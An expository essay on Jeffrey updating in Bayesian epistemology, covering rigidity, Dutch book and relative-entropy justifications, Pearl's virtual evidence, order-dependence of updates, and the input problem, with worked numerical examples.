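# Jeffrey updating: how to revise beliefs on uncertain evidence

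## How should beliefs change when the evidence is not certain?

Jeffrey updating is a way of revising degrees of belief when an experience makes some possibilities more likely and others less so without settling which is true. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) as a generalization of the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Philosophers also call it Jeffrey conditionalization, probability kinematics, or simply Jeffrey's rule.

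The rule belongs to Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, so they add up to 1 over a partition, which is a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. The conditional credence in A given E, written P(A | E), is the credence that A and E are both true divided by the credence in E.

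In conditionalization, the standard Bayesian update, a person who learns E for certain sets their new credence in A to their old credence in A given E. For example, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises their credence that it landed on six from 1/6 to 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this update into two stages. Experience first raises the probability of E to 1, without inference, and the person then calculates all their other credences.

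Conditionalization applies only when an observation makes some proposition certain, and few observations do. It also makes that certainty permanent. If P(E) = 1, then P(E | F) = 1 for every F with a credence above zero, so no later conditionalization can lower the credence in E. A person who glimpses a piece of cloth in poor light and conditionalizes on its being green can never learn by the same method that it was blue.

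### The cloth by candlelight

Jeffrey gives the example of a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The observer thinks it looks green but allows that it could be blue or, less probably, violet. The figures below are illustrative. The last column shows the observer's credence that the cloth will sell tomorrow, given each colour.

| Colour | Credence before the look | Credence after the look | Credence in a sale, given the colour |
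|---|---|---|---|
| Green | .30 | .70 | .40 |
| Blue | .30 | .25 | .40 |
| Violet | .40 | .05 | .80 |

Before the look, the credence in a sale is (.30 × .40) + (.30 × .40) + (.40 × .80) = .56. By candlelight the observer learns something about the cloth's colour but nothing about customers, so the credence in a sale given each colour, shown in the last column, stays the same. After the look, the credence in a sale is (.70 × .40) + (.25 × .40) + (.05 × .80) = .42. It falls because violet cloth is the most likely to sell, and the credence that this cloth is violet has dropped from .40 to .05.

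A defender of conditionalization can reply that the observer, though unsure of the colour, is certain of something else, such as how the cloth looked, and should conditionalize on that. Jeffrey answered this in a 1983 essay, *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, with an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a record of either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud reading Shakespeare, and has a credence of about .5 in each. Once the voice sounds, the listener's credence in Gielgud rises to about .9. Definite features of the sound caused that shift and made it reasonable, but the listener cannot put them into a sentence, and would not recognize the immensely long sentence that described them if somebody else wrote it out. The listener therefore has no sentence to conditionalize on. Jeffrey saw no irrationality in this, since people recognize friends'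 faces and handwriting the same way.

This seems right about people. It is less convincing for an ideal reasoner, who might be able to supply the missing sentence. Jeffrey's wider philosophy, radical probabilism, grew out of his refusal to make that ideal the standard.

### The rule and its derivation

Write P for the old credences and Q for the new ones, and suppose that experience directly changes the credences over a partition E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ. Jeffrey's rule is then:

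Q(A) = P(A | E₁) Q(E₁) + P(A | E₂) Q(E₂) + … + P(A | Eₙ) Q(Eₙ)

The new credence in A is an average of the old conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in the members of the partition. The derivation is short. By the law of total probability, any coherent set of credences, the new set included, satisfies

Q(A) = Q(A | E₁) Q(E₁) + Q(A | E₂) Q(E₂) + … + Q(A | Eₙ) Q(Eₙ)

Rigidity is the condition that the update does not change credences conditional on any member of the partition, so Q(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ) for every A and every i. Substituting this into the law of total probability for Q gives Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, applying the rule to the proposition "A and Eᵢ" and dividing by Q(Eᵢ) gives rigidity. A coherent person therefore follows Jeffrey's rule if and only if their update satisfies rigidity.

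Jeffrey gives a medical example in an online textbook chapter, *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*. After examining tissue from a pancreatic tumour, a pathologist has credences of 1/3 in islet cell carcinoma, 1/6 in ductal cell carcinoma and 1/2 in a benign tumour. Her credences in five-year survival given those diagnoses are .4, .6 and .9, and the examination has not changed them. Her overall credence in survival is therefore about .683.

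Conditionalization is the special case of Jeffrey updating in which one member of the partition, E₁, gets probability 1. The other terms of the sum are then zero, so Q(A) = P(A | E₁). An update is reversible as long as no colour's probability has reached 0 or 1, so a later look in daylight can make violet probable again.

### When rigidity is reasonable

Rigidity is an assumption about what a person learned from an experience, and it can be false even when the evidence is certain. In the same chapter, Jeffrey imagines a bag of jelly beans in which the green ones are half lime and half mint. A person draws a bean and sees that it is green, so conditionalizing on "green" gives a credence of 1/2 in mint. But the person also knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of this particular shade, so the right credence is 2/3. Seeing the shade gave the person information about flavour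 beyond the fact that the bean is green. If they had instead learned the colour from a completely reliable telegram that read only "green", they would not have had that information, and 1/2 would have been correct.

The same failure can occur in the cloth example. If the candlelight also reveals a tear, the credence in a sale given green should drop, and .42 is the wrong answer. Rigidity is reasonable when the experience gives evidence about other matters only by giving evidence about the partition.

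Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, state this exactly. They use a larger model that includes the probability of each possible observation in each possible world. They also assume that the observations are accurate, meaning that the members of the partition really do have the stated probabilities once the observation has occurred. Jeffrey's rule then agrees with conditionalizing on having made the observation if and only if, within each member of the partition, that observation was equally probable in every possible world. The jelly bean example violates this condition because a mint bean is more likely than a lime one to produce that shade.

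In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditionalizing on "the car is not behind door 3" gives door 1 a credence of 1/2. The correct credence is 1/3 if the host chooses at random when both other doors hide goats, because he is then twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1. Grünwald and Halpern find that their condition is hard to satisfy outside special cases. But when every possible observation concerns the same partition, at least one assignment of prior probabilities satisfies it.

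A finer partition can often restore rigidity, as dividing "green" by shade does for the jelly beans. But Jeffrey points out that if the partition is so fine that each member is a single possible world, rigidity holds trivially and the person must choose every new credence without help from the rule. A useful partition has to be coarse enough to save effort and fine enough to capture everything the experience conveyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no generally accepted account of when it is rational to keep conditional credences rigid.

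### Arguments for the rule

The best-known argument for Jeffrey's rule uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss. David Lewis devised one against people who plan to violate conditionalization, and Brad Armendt extended the method to Jeffrey's rule in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980).

In the cloth example, the observer's credence in a sale given violet is .80. Suppose the observer's way of updating will lower this to .60 after the look, whatever happens to the credences over colours. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows.

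1. Before the look, the bookmaker sells the observer a bet for 80 cents. It pays $1 if the cloth is violet and sells, and refunds the price if the cloth is not violet.
2. The bookmaker also sells, for 4 cents, a side bet that pays 10 cents if the cloth is violet. With a credence of .40 in violet, that is a fair price.
3. After the look, the bookmaker buys from the observer a bet with the same terms as the first, at the observer's new price of 60 cents.

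If the cloth is violet, the two large bets cancel except for the 20-cent difference in their prices, which the observer loses. The observer wins back 6 cents on the side bet and ends 14 cents down. If the cloth is not violet, both large bets are refunded and the observer loses the 4 cents.

The argument requires the bookmaker to know, before the observer looks, how the observer will update and which partition the look will affect. The bookmaker cannot use this strategy against someone whose conditional credences shift unpredictably, however erratic the shifts.

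Armendt also considers an agent whose conditional credence will rise or fall depending on the new credence in E. The Dutch book against this agent requires a further condition, that given E, information about what the agent's new credence in E will be makes no difference to A. This is plausible for most propositions. For example, given that a coin is fair, the credence in heads on the tenth toss is 1/2, whatever the agent will think about the coin's fairness after the ninth. The condition fails when A concerns the agent's own future beliefs or something correlated with them, and for such propositions breaking Jeffrey's rule need not lead to a loss. According to Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Brian Skyrms proved a converse in 1987, that a bookmaker cannot make a Dutch book of this kind against someone who follows the rule.

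Sure losses alone are weak evidence of irrationality, because anyone can decline to bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it is more promising to treat the book as a sign of a self-defeating way of evaluating options, though critics can reject the link between credences and preferences that even this reading assumes. On that reading, the observer is at fault for planning to value a conditional bet at 80 cents now and 60 cents later, even though the look will provide no evidence relevant to that bet.

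A second argument for Jeffrey's rule is that it changes the prior as little as the new values allow. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new credences Q are from the old credences P. It is the sum, over all possible worlds w, of Q(w) × log(Q(w)/P(w)), and it is zero when nothing has changed. Among all credences that give the members of the partition their required new values, those from Jeffrey's rule have the smallest relative entropy to the prior. This is because relative entropy is the sum of two parts. The first measures the change across the partition, which the new values already fix. The second measures the change inside each member, which is never negative and is zero exactly when the update is rigid.

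Jeffrey did not think this result justified his rule. He already knew that the rule was equivalent to rigidity, and he took the result to show that relative entropy was an adequate measure of closeness. The jelly bean example supports him, because the smallest change there is the wrong one. Wagner, in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013), adds that people who routinely minimize relative entropy skip the question of whether rigidity holds, and that a natural generalization of Jeffrey's rule does not always minimize relative entropy. Attempts to start from accuracy face the same problem. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) derive conditionalization from a norm of minimizing the inaccuracy of one's credences, but they can derive Jeffrey's rule from that norm only by imposing rigidity from the start.

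*Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (Jacobs, 2021) proves that updating by Jeffrey's rule reduces the relative entropy between the observed distribution of evidence and the distribution that the agent's hypotheses predict. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) gives a shorter proof. This newer theorem concerns fit to the evidence, whereas the older one concerns closeness to the prior. A closer fit is desirable only if the distribution given to the rule is worth matching.

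### Cases that cause trouble

Trpin's main example depends on that proviso. Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample of either strain A or strain B, with a credence of .5 in each. A certain characteristic appears in any inspected part of strain A with probability .75 and in every part of strain B. The sample is in fact strain B, so the characteristic is always present. Freya inspects 40 different parts, and after each inspection her credence that the characteristic is present in that part is .7. Rigidity holds throughout, yet her credence in strain A rises to .6 after one inspection, .89 after ten and about .99 after forty.

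The prior makes little difference. Had Freya begun at .99 in strain B, two inspections would have brought her down to .53. With only these two strains possible, she ends up favouring the true one if her credence in the characteristic stays above .875. The problem also arises when her credence is not a constant .7. With five possible strains and credences that alternate between .9 and .6, she becomes about .99 confident of a strain in which the characteristic appears three times in four, even though it is again always present. Under the rule, she comes to favour the hypothesis whose predicted frequency matches her average credence in the characteristic.

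Trpin calls these observations non-misleading because the characteristic is present each time and Freya thinks it more likely present than absent. Trpin also discusses a good objection. Freya's credence in the characteristic was .875 before the first inspection, so moving to .7 lowers her odds from 7 to 1 to 7 to 3. She is therefore treating each look as evidence against the characteristic, and a hypothesis that predicts it with certainty should lose credence. Trpin replies that the rule then favors the subjective side of her experience over the facts, and that a rational agent who can foresee this outcome should not use it. The objection seems stronger than the reply, but it shifts the difficulty to the rule's inputs. Somebody who takes a raw confidence level from each look and enters it into the rule will go wrong, so there must be some constraint on the inputs, but the rule itself contains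 none, which philosophers call the input problem.

In other cases the rule has no input. Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, from 1981, concerns a soldier of the Blue Army lost in a region that is half Blue territory and half Red. Each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she assigns each of the four areas a credence of 1/4. Before her radio fails, her headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

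Judy has learned a conditional probability. Rigidity fails on the partition into Red and Blue, because the message changed a credence conditional on Red. Rigidity is unobjectionable on the partition into Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and Blue, but she cannot apply Jeffrey's rule without a new credence in Blue, which the message did not supply.

Van Fraassen's audiences overwhelmingly answered that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. Minimizing relative entropy raises it to about .53, and would raise it for any announced odds except even ones. Grove and Halpern (2013) object in *Probability Update* that if Judy knew beforehand that she would hear some uneven odds, this method implies she should become more confident of Blue before the message arrived. Van Fraassen credits Peter Williams with a difficulty for the popular answer. Suppose the message had made Judy certain that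 if she was in Red territory, she was in the Headquarters area. That looks equivalent to "you are not in the Red Second Company area", and conditionalizing on this second statement raises the probability of Blue to 2/3.

Grove and Halpern defend the popular answer by conditionalizing in a larger space, made up of the opinions headquarters might hold about where Judy is. With a uniform prior over those opinions, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. They acknowledge that this result depends on what else headquarters might have said and on how one defines "uniform".

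Richard Bradley, in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005), argues that changes in conditional belief can be as basic as changes over a partition, and offers a separate model for them, now known as Adams conditioning after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Suppose experience changes the credences over A₁, …, Aₙ conditional on B. The agent keeps the credence in B, every credence conditional on not-B, and every credence conditional on B together with one of the Aᵢ. For any proposition X the new credence is

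Q(X) = P(X and not-B) + P(B) × [P(X | A₁ and B) Q(A₁ | B) + … + P(X | Aₙ and B) Q(Aₙ | B)]

With Red territory as B, Adams conditioning gives Judy probabilities of 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company, which is the popular answer. This is Jeffrey's rule on the three-way partition with Blue held at its old value. It therefore needs the same kind of defence as rigidity does. Here, the message must have no bearing on whether she is in Red territory. If headquarters meant "you are not in the Red Second Company area", the message does have a bearing on this, and Adams conditioning gives the wrong answer. Bradley allows that such conditions can fail, and regards updating rules more as tools of judgement than as valid rules of inference.

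## How does Pearl's virtual evidence differ from Jeffrey's rule?

Jeffrey's rule starts from new credences over a partition and does not include a method for arriving at them. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), a founding text on Bayesian networks, the computer scientist Judea Pearl described another way to handle uncertain evidence, called virtual evidence. A person states how strongly the evidence favours each alternative, then calculates the new credences in three steps.

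1. For each member Eᵢ of the partition, the person states a likelihood λᵢ, which represents how probable the evidence is if Eᵢ is true.
2. They multiply their prior credence in each Eᵢ by λᵢ.
3. They normalize, dividing each product by the sum of all the products so that the new credences add up to 1.

As a formula:

Q(Eᵢ) = λᵢ P(Eᵢ) / [λ₁ P(E₁) + … + λₙ P(Eₙ)]

Doubling every λ doubles the top and the bottom of this fraction, so only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one alternative divided by its probability under another. With two alternatives, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The Bayes factor is the new odds divided by the old odds, so for virtual evidence it equals the likelihood ratio. All other credences follow as they do under Jeffrey's rule, because virtual evidence over a partition also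 satisfies rigidity.

### One report, two readings

Suppose a person with a credence of .2 in E receives the report "70% for E". If they treat the 70% as an input to Jeffrey's rule, their new credence in E is .7. If they treat it as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7:3, their prior odds of 1:4 become 7:12, and their new credence is 7/19, or about .37.

Dividing each new credence by the old one converts a Jeffrey input into virtual evidence. If a credence rises from .2 to .7, the ratio is .7/.2 to .3/.8, or 28:3. In the cloth example, the look by candlelight gives virtual evidence of 56:20:3 for green, blue and violet. The table applies the same ratios to a second observer, who began with a credence of .80 in violet.

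| Colour | Likelihood | First observer, before | First observer, after | Second observer, before | Second observer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 56 | .30 | .70 | .10 | .56 |
| Blue | 20 | .30 | .25 | .10 | .20 |
| Violet | 3 | .40 | .05 | .80 | .24 |

The second observer could not use the first observer's .70, .25 and .05 as inputs to Jeffrey's rule, because those numbers already reflect the first observer's prior. The two methods can express the same updates but need different inputs. According to Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, Jeffrey's rule takes as input the effect of the evidence on a person's beliefs, which depends on what they believed before, while Pearl's method takes only the strength of the evidence.

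Someone who enters a final opinion as a likelihood counts the prior twice. The opposite mistake, entering a likelihood as a final opinion, discards the prior. Freya, the microbiologist in Trpin's example, arguably makes this second mistake. Suppose her .7 after each inspection means that what she saw favours the characteristic by 7:3. The likelihood is then (.75 × 7) + (.25 × 3) = 6 for strain A and 7 for strain B. Each inspection multiplies the odds on strain B, the true one, by 7/6. After forty inspections her credence in strain B is above .99, whereas Jeffrey's rule had brought her to about .99 in strain A.

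### Which input is easier to judge?

Pearl thought that people can judge the strength of evidence more reliably than its final effect on their beliefs. In one of his examples, Mr Holmes telephones his neighbour Mrs Gibbon to ask whether his burglar alarm has sounded. She is tipsy and rambles instead of answering, and Holmes gathers only that there is perhaps an 80% chance that she heard it. He cannot estimate how probable that exact conversation was, given an alarm, without considering every other way it might have gone. He also cannot get his final credence from the conversation alone, because that credence depends on how often the alarm sounds and on what else he has heard. Pearl therefore takes the 80% to mean that the conversation was four times as probable if the alarm sounded as if it did not. If Holmes began with a credence of 1% in the alarm, he ends at about 4%.

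This is persuasive for testimony, because a speaker rarely knows what the listener already believes. It is less persuasive for perception, because someone who glances at a cloth forms an opinion about its colour but may be unable to say how much of that opinion came from the glance and how much from what they expected to see.

Pearl also warned that rigidity can fail, and Jeffrey's candle example can illustrate how. Suppose that the cloth is green or blue, the candle is plain or tinted, and each of the four combinations has a credence of 1/4. Green cloth looks green with probability .9 by either candle. Blue cloth looks green with probability .1 by a plain candle and .7 by a tinted one. If the cloth looks green, the credence that it is green should rise to .69, and the credence that the candle is tinted should rise from .50 to .62. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the two colours, leaves the credence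 that the candle is tinted at .50, because the colour of the cloth and the type of candle were initially independent.

Virtual evidence entered over the two colours would make the same mistake. Pearl's approach does better only if the person also represents how the candle affects the cloth's appearance. A Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, makes this harder to overlook. Its builder has to draw an arrow to the observation from everything that affects it, including the candle.

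Virtual evidence also fits the way such networks calculate. In Pearl's method of belief propagation, neighbouring variables exchange messages, which carry probabilities along the arrows and likelihoods against them. Each variable's new credences come from multiplying its incoming messages together and normalizing, and virtual evidence enters this product as one more likelihood message.

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives an example with a medical test. A disease has a prior probability of 1%, and the test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who do not. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. Pearl's method weights the positive and negative results by .8 and .2, which gives a likelihood of (.8 × .9) + (.2 × .1) = .74 for disease and (.8 × .05) + (.2 × .95) = .23 for no disease. The probability of disease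 rises to about 3%.

Jeffrey's rule gives about 12%. The gap is large because the prior probability of a positive result was only about 6%. Jeffrey's rule raises it to 80%, while virtual evidence of 8:2 raises it only to about 20%.

Likelihood ratios also make it easier to combine several people's evidence. In an example from Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, two experts examine an artefact to assess a hypothesis with prior odds of 3:1. One expert reports evidence of 4:1 in its favour and the other reports 1:2, so the combined odds are 3 × 4 × 1/2, or 6:1. If both experts started from the same prior and reported their posterior odds instead, they would give 12:1 and 3:2. Multiplying those by the prior would count it three times and give 54:1.

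Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent given the truth about the artefact. If two experts each report 4:1 based on the same laboratory test, their combined evidence is worth 4:1, not 16:1.

### Certain evidence of a signal

A person can also treat virtual evidence as ordinary evidence about an event that their original credences left out. Let S be the event of receiving the report "70% for E". The person extends their probability function to S by setting P(S | E) = .7 and P(S | not-E) = .3, and assumes that S depends on nothing else once the truth about E is fixed. With a prior of .2 in E, the credence in S is (.2 × .7) + (.8 × .3) = .38, and conditionalizing on S gives E a credence of .14/.38, which is 7/19 again. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* accordingly describes using likelihood ratios as conditionalizing on a "virtual condition".

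The conversion lets us represent a Jeffrey update, too, as conditionalizing on an added event S. To get from .2 to .7, the person can set P(S | E) = .28 and P(S | not-E) = .03. But that alone doesn't vindicate conditionalization, because someone who picks those two numbers afterwards to get .7 has only redescribed the update. Conditionalizing on S helps find the new probability only if the person had some view, before the report came, of how probable the report was under each alternative.

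A robot can have such a view by design. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, imagines building one that searches for objects such as mushrooms using an array of light sensors. Different surroundings can produce the same signal, so no signal settles what is there. He improves the design in stages:

1. Each signal comes with fixed new probabilities for the possible surroundings, which the robot enters into Jeffrey's rule. But a new signal then wipes out whatever the robot had already learned about those possibilities.
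2. Each possible state of the surroundings comes with fixed probabilities for the signals. The robot multiplies these by its prior and normalizes, so it keeps its earlier information. This is virtual evidence.
3. The probabilities of the signals become part of the robot's own beliefs, so that it can learn how its sensors behave. Updating is now conditionalization on the signal.

In the third design, the robot is certain of propositions that stand for its signals, but not of anything about mushrooms. These propositions can be bare tags such as "A" and "B", so the robot needs no knowledge of electronics. This partly answers Jeffrey's example of the recorded voice, in which the listener could not put the sound into a sentence, because a tag doesn't have to describe the signal. The third design can also handle signals that are not independent. Two successive frames from a motionless camera give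 the robot little more information than one does, and it can learn to expect the second frame given the first.

To an outside observer, the robot still follows Jeffrey's rule over the possible surroundings. The tags supply the new credences that the rule needs, which is Schwarz's answer to the input problem. This answer requires a prior probability for every possible signal under every hypothesis. A designer can supply these probabilities for a thermometer, but it is much harder to believe that a person has them for every voice they might hear.

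*The Value of Uncertain Evidence* favors keeping the original, smaller space and specifying the uncertain evidence by likelihood ratios, without recasting it as certain. The person then doesn't need a prior over signals, but still needs a source for the ratios.

### Choosing between the methods

Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's method as improvement. A person corrects their beliefs when they accept the new probabilities as the actual state of affairs, and improves them when they add further evidence to what they already have. One of his examples of correction is a system of software agents in which each must replace its belief about a shared variable with another agent's.

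The two methods also leave beliefs unchanged under different conditions. Virtual evidence does so when every alternative has the same likelihood, while Jeffrey's rule does so when the new credences match the old ones. In the medical example, a person who is 50% sure that the test is positive has learned nothing under Pearl's method, so the probability of disease stays at 1%. Jeffrey's rule raises it to about 8%, because 50% is far above their earlier credence of 6%. Jacobs concedes that his terms are vague and offers no procedure for choosing the right rule.

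In later work, Jacobs and Stein (2023) draw a more definite contrast in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, associating each rule with its own notion of likelihood. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, applies both notions to a disease with 5% prevalence and a test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 40% of people without it. Three tests produce two positive results and one negative.

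Pearl's method multiplies the likelihoods, which is correct when all three tests are on one patient. The likelihood ratio is (.9 × .9 × .1) to (.4 × .4 × .6), or 81:96, so the probability of disease falls to about 4.3%. Jeffrey's rule updates on each result separately and averages the answers, as though each test were on a new person from the population. A positive test alone gives 10.6% and a negative one .9%, so the probability of disease rises to the average, about 7.4%.

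Jacobs sent the problem to about a hundred academic colleagues, and seventeen replied. Several updated with Pearl's method and nobody used Jeffrey's, although some calculated the likelihood of the data in the way that goes with Jeffrey's rule. He shows that updating by either method makes the data more probable under that method's own notion of likelihood, but may not under the other's. The sample is small and he did not specify whether the tests were on one patient, so the replies are mainly evidence that specialists do not share a convention.

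The theorem that Jeffrey's rule brings predictions closer to observed frequencies supports the population reading. In the same example, the predicted rate of positive tests was 42.5% and the observed rate was two in three. Jeffrey's rule raises the prediction to 43.7%, while Pearl's lowers it to 42.1%. Pinzón and Palamidessi prove the theorem by identifying Jeffrey's rule with a step of the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from data. They assume independent cases, each with its own hidden cause. The algorithm repeats the update on the same data until the estimate settles, which here would be at a prevalence of about 53%. This is a sensible way to fit a population to a large sample, but a doctor should not use it for one patient with three results.

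Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, base the choice between the two methods on what the evidence literally means. For example, a student estimates gravity by timing a ball as it falls one metre. The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, with an error of 0.03. If the error describes where the true time probably lies, given the reading, the student should use Jeffrey's rule. If it describes where the reading would probably fall, given the true time, the student should use virtual evidence.

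They also find that virtual evidence is always compatible with the original model, whereas a Jeffrey input may not be. Observations cannot, on average, widen the spread of a person's credence. A model that already predicts the fall time to within .01 seconds is therefore incompatible with a measurement that always leaves an error of .03 seconds.

Munk and colleagues assumed that Jeffrey's rule was correct and tested what happened when someone used another method. For a falling ball, both Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence gave results that comfortably included the true value of gravity. For a simulated planet modelled on Kepler-90g, the estimates of the orbital period differed significantly. In a simpler model, the difference ranged from large to invisible. It disappeared when the prior was very broad compared with the error, because a nearly flat prior adds almost nothing to the likelihoods.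 The experiments measure the effect of misreading an error bar and do not show that either rule is better in general. Munk and colleagues suspect that physicists often use virtual evidence when their error bars require Jeffrey's rule.

The first version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, may have used Jeffrey's rule without its designers describing it that way (Hamelryck and Mardia, 2025, *AlphaFold's Bayesian Roots in Probability Kinematics*). One part of the system gives a prior over the angles along the protein's backbone. This prior is good for neighbouring parts of the chain but poor for distant ones, because small errors in the angles accumulate. Another part predicts the distances between pairs of amino acids. AlphaFold combines the two by multiplying the prior probability of a structure by the newly predicted probability of its distances,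 then dividing by the probability those distances had before.

This division converts Jeffrey's rule to virtual evidence, just as dividing .7 by .2 did. AlphaFold's designers had justified it by a loose analogy with the physics of liquids. Hamelryck and Mardia tested it in a toy model, a random walk of five steps, by giving the distance from start to finish a new distribution. With the division, the largest gap between the target and resulting cumulative distributions was .04 to .08. Without it, the prior was counted twice and the gap was .62 to .70.

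The match with AlphaFold is approximate, because the system treats the distances as independent although they aren't, and its prior probabilities for them are only estimates. Its more accurate successors, AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3, have no such explicit probabilistic interpretation.

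## Should the order in which uncertain evidence arrives matter?

Two updates commute if they give the same result in either order. Conditionalization always commutes, because someone who learns E and F in either order ends with their original credences conditional on both. Jeffrey's rule does not always commute. In an example from Demski, an agent that sets its credence in B to 60% and then its credence in A to 60% ends with different credences than if it had made the two updates in the opposite order.

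| | Start | B to 60%, then A to 60% | A to 60%, then B to 60% | Evidence of 3:2 for each, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| B only | 20 | 20 | 18.5 | 19 |
| A only | 20 | 18.5 | 20 | 19 |
| Neither | 30 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

A and B tend to occur together, so raising one raises the other. When the agent moves B to 60%, A rises to 52%. When it then moves A to 60%, B rises again, to 61.5%. In either order, the proposition updated first ends at 61.5% and the other at 60%. In the last column, the agent uses virtual evidence, which only multiplies the credences and normalizes them, so the order makes no difference.

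Often the order should not matter. Frank Döring gives the case of somebody trying to work out where in an aircraft a bomb exploded. The answer should not depend on which row of intact seats they noticed first. In other cases the order should matter. Roger Rosenkrantz imagines a child who has knocked over a jar of paint and is wondering whether a spanking will follow. A scowl and then a laugh from a parent is a better sign than a laugh and then a scowl. The order is itself part of the evidence here, so the example does not show that the same evidence can support different conclusions.

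### Same numbers, different experiences

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's rule by arguing that swapping the order of the updated probabilities does not just swap the order of the same experiences. When the update on A comes second in Demski's example, the experience raises A's probability from 52% to 60%. When the update comes first, the experience raises it from 50% to 60%, so that experience must have been stronger evidence. Daniel Osherson makes a similar point about a look at the sky that raises someone's credence in rain from .5 to .7. If a weather report had first lowered that credence to .3, only a more threatening sky could have raised it to .7.

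This answers the charge of irrationality, but we still need a way to tell when two people have had the same experiences in opposite orders. That requires a measure of what an experience contributes regardless of when it comes, and the philosopher Hartry Field proposed one in 1978. He assigned each experience a proposition E and a number β that measures how strongly the experience favours E. The person multiplies their odds on E by β and revises all other credences by Jeffrey's rule. This is equivalent to virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of β, though Field proposed it ten years before Pearl's book. Since β is also the Bayes factor, Field's updates commute for the same reason as those in the last column of the table.

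Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that identical learning should be represented by identical Bayes factors rather than identical new credences. He proved that two Jeffrey updates commute if each has the same Bayes factor in both orders and, with some exceptions, only if it does. The reason is simple when all four combinations of E and F have some credence. An update on E multiplies the odds of "E and F" against "F without E" by its Bayes factor. An update on F leaves those odds alone, because F is true in both combinations. Whichever update comes first, the final odds are the original odds times the Bayes factor for E, so if both orders lead to the same credences, that factor must be the same in both. A parallel argument applies to F. Conversely, the original odds and the two Bayes factors determine all the final odds, so if the factors are the same in both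 orders, the final credences are too. Exceptions arise when some combinations are impossible, for instance when E and F are the same proposition.

In Demski's example, the Bayes factor for A is 1.5 if A is updated first and about 1.38 if it is updated second, so the updates cannot commute. According to Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, Jeffrey once mistakenly tried to secure commutativity with relevance quotients, which divide the new credence in a proposition by the old one. Order still matters with this method, because multiplying the credences in A and B by 1.2 in turn leaves the one updated first at 62% and the other at 62.4%. Wagner reports that Jeffrey later found the remedy but never discussed it in print.

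### Looking twice

Field hoped that the sensory stimulus alone would determine β. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating an experience would then have far too much effect. Suppose one look at a cloth raises the credence that it is green from .3 to .6, a Bayes factor of 3.5. On Field's view, a second look from the same place in the same light would raise it to .84 and a third to .95, although the person learns very little from either.

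Wagner answers that we learn nothing from the repeated looks, so their Bayes factor is 1. That keeps his theorems intact but abandons Field's hope, because the factor now depends on what the person has already seen, which may not be clear from their current credences about the cloth. Two people might each have a credence of .6 that the cloth is green, one because of a look and the other because of a friend's remark. If both now take the look that the first has already taken, the first should stay at about .6 and the second should rise well above it.

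Schwarz concludes that if people have credences only about ordinary matters such as the cloth's colour, those credences and the nature of an experience do not determine how they should respond to it. In James Hawthorne's 2004 model, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule also depend on earlier experiences. Schwarz finds this unattractive because an agent's present credences would no longer contain all the information it needs from its past. His robot avoids the problem by having credences about its own signals.

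Another of Döring's examples seems to show that even a first look has no fixed Bayes factor. Two people glimpse a shirt under a neon light, and it looks bluish green to both. One was nearly sure it was blue and is now less sure, while the other thought blue unlikely and now finds it more likely. The Bayes factor for "blue" is below 1 for the first person and above 1 for the second.

A finer partition can explain this case. Suppose the look has relative likelihoods of 20 for blue, 40 for turquoise and 1 for red. Someone who began with .9 in blue and .1 in turquoise falls to .82 in blue. Someone who began with .1 in blue and .9 in red rises to .69 in blue. The likelihoods are the same for both people, but the first person's alternative to blue was turquoise and the second's was red.

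### The input problem

Rudolf Carnap raised the input problem in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule but given it up because he could not say what should determine the new credences. According to Schwarz, Jeffrey never answered this question, and nobody since has found a plausible answer within Jeffrey's framework.

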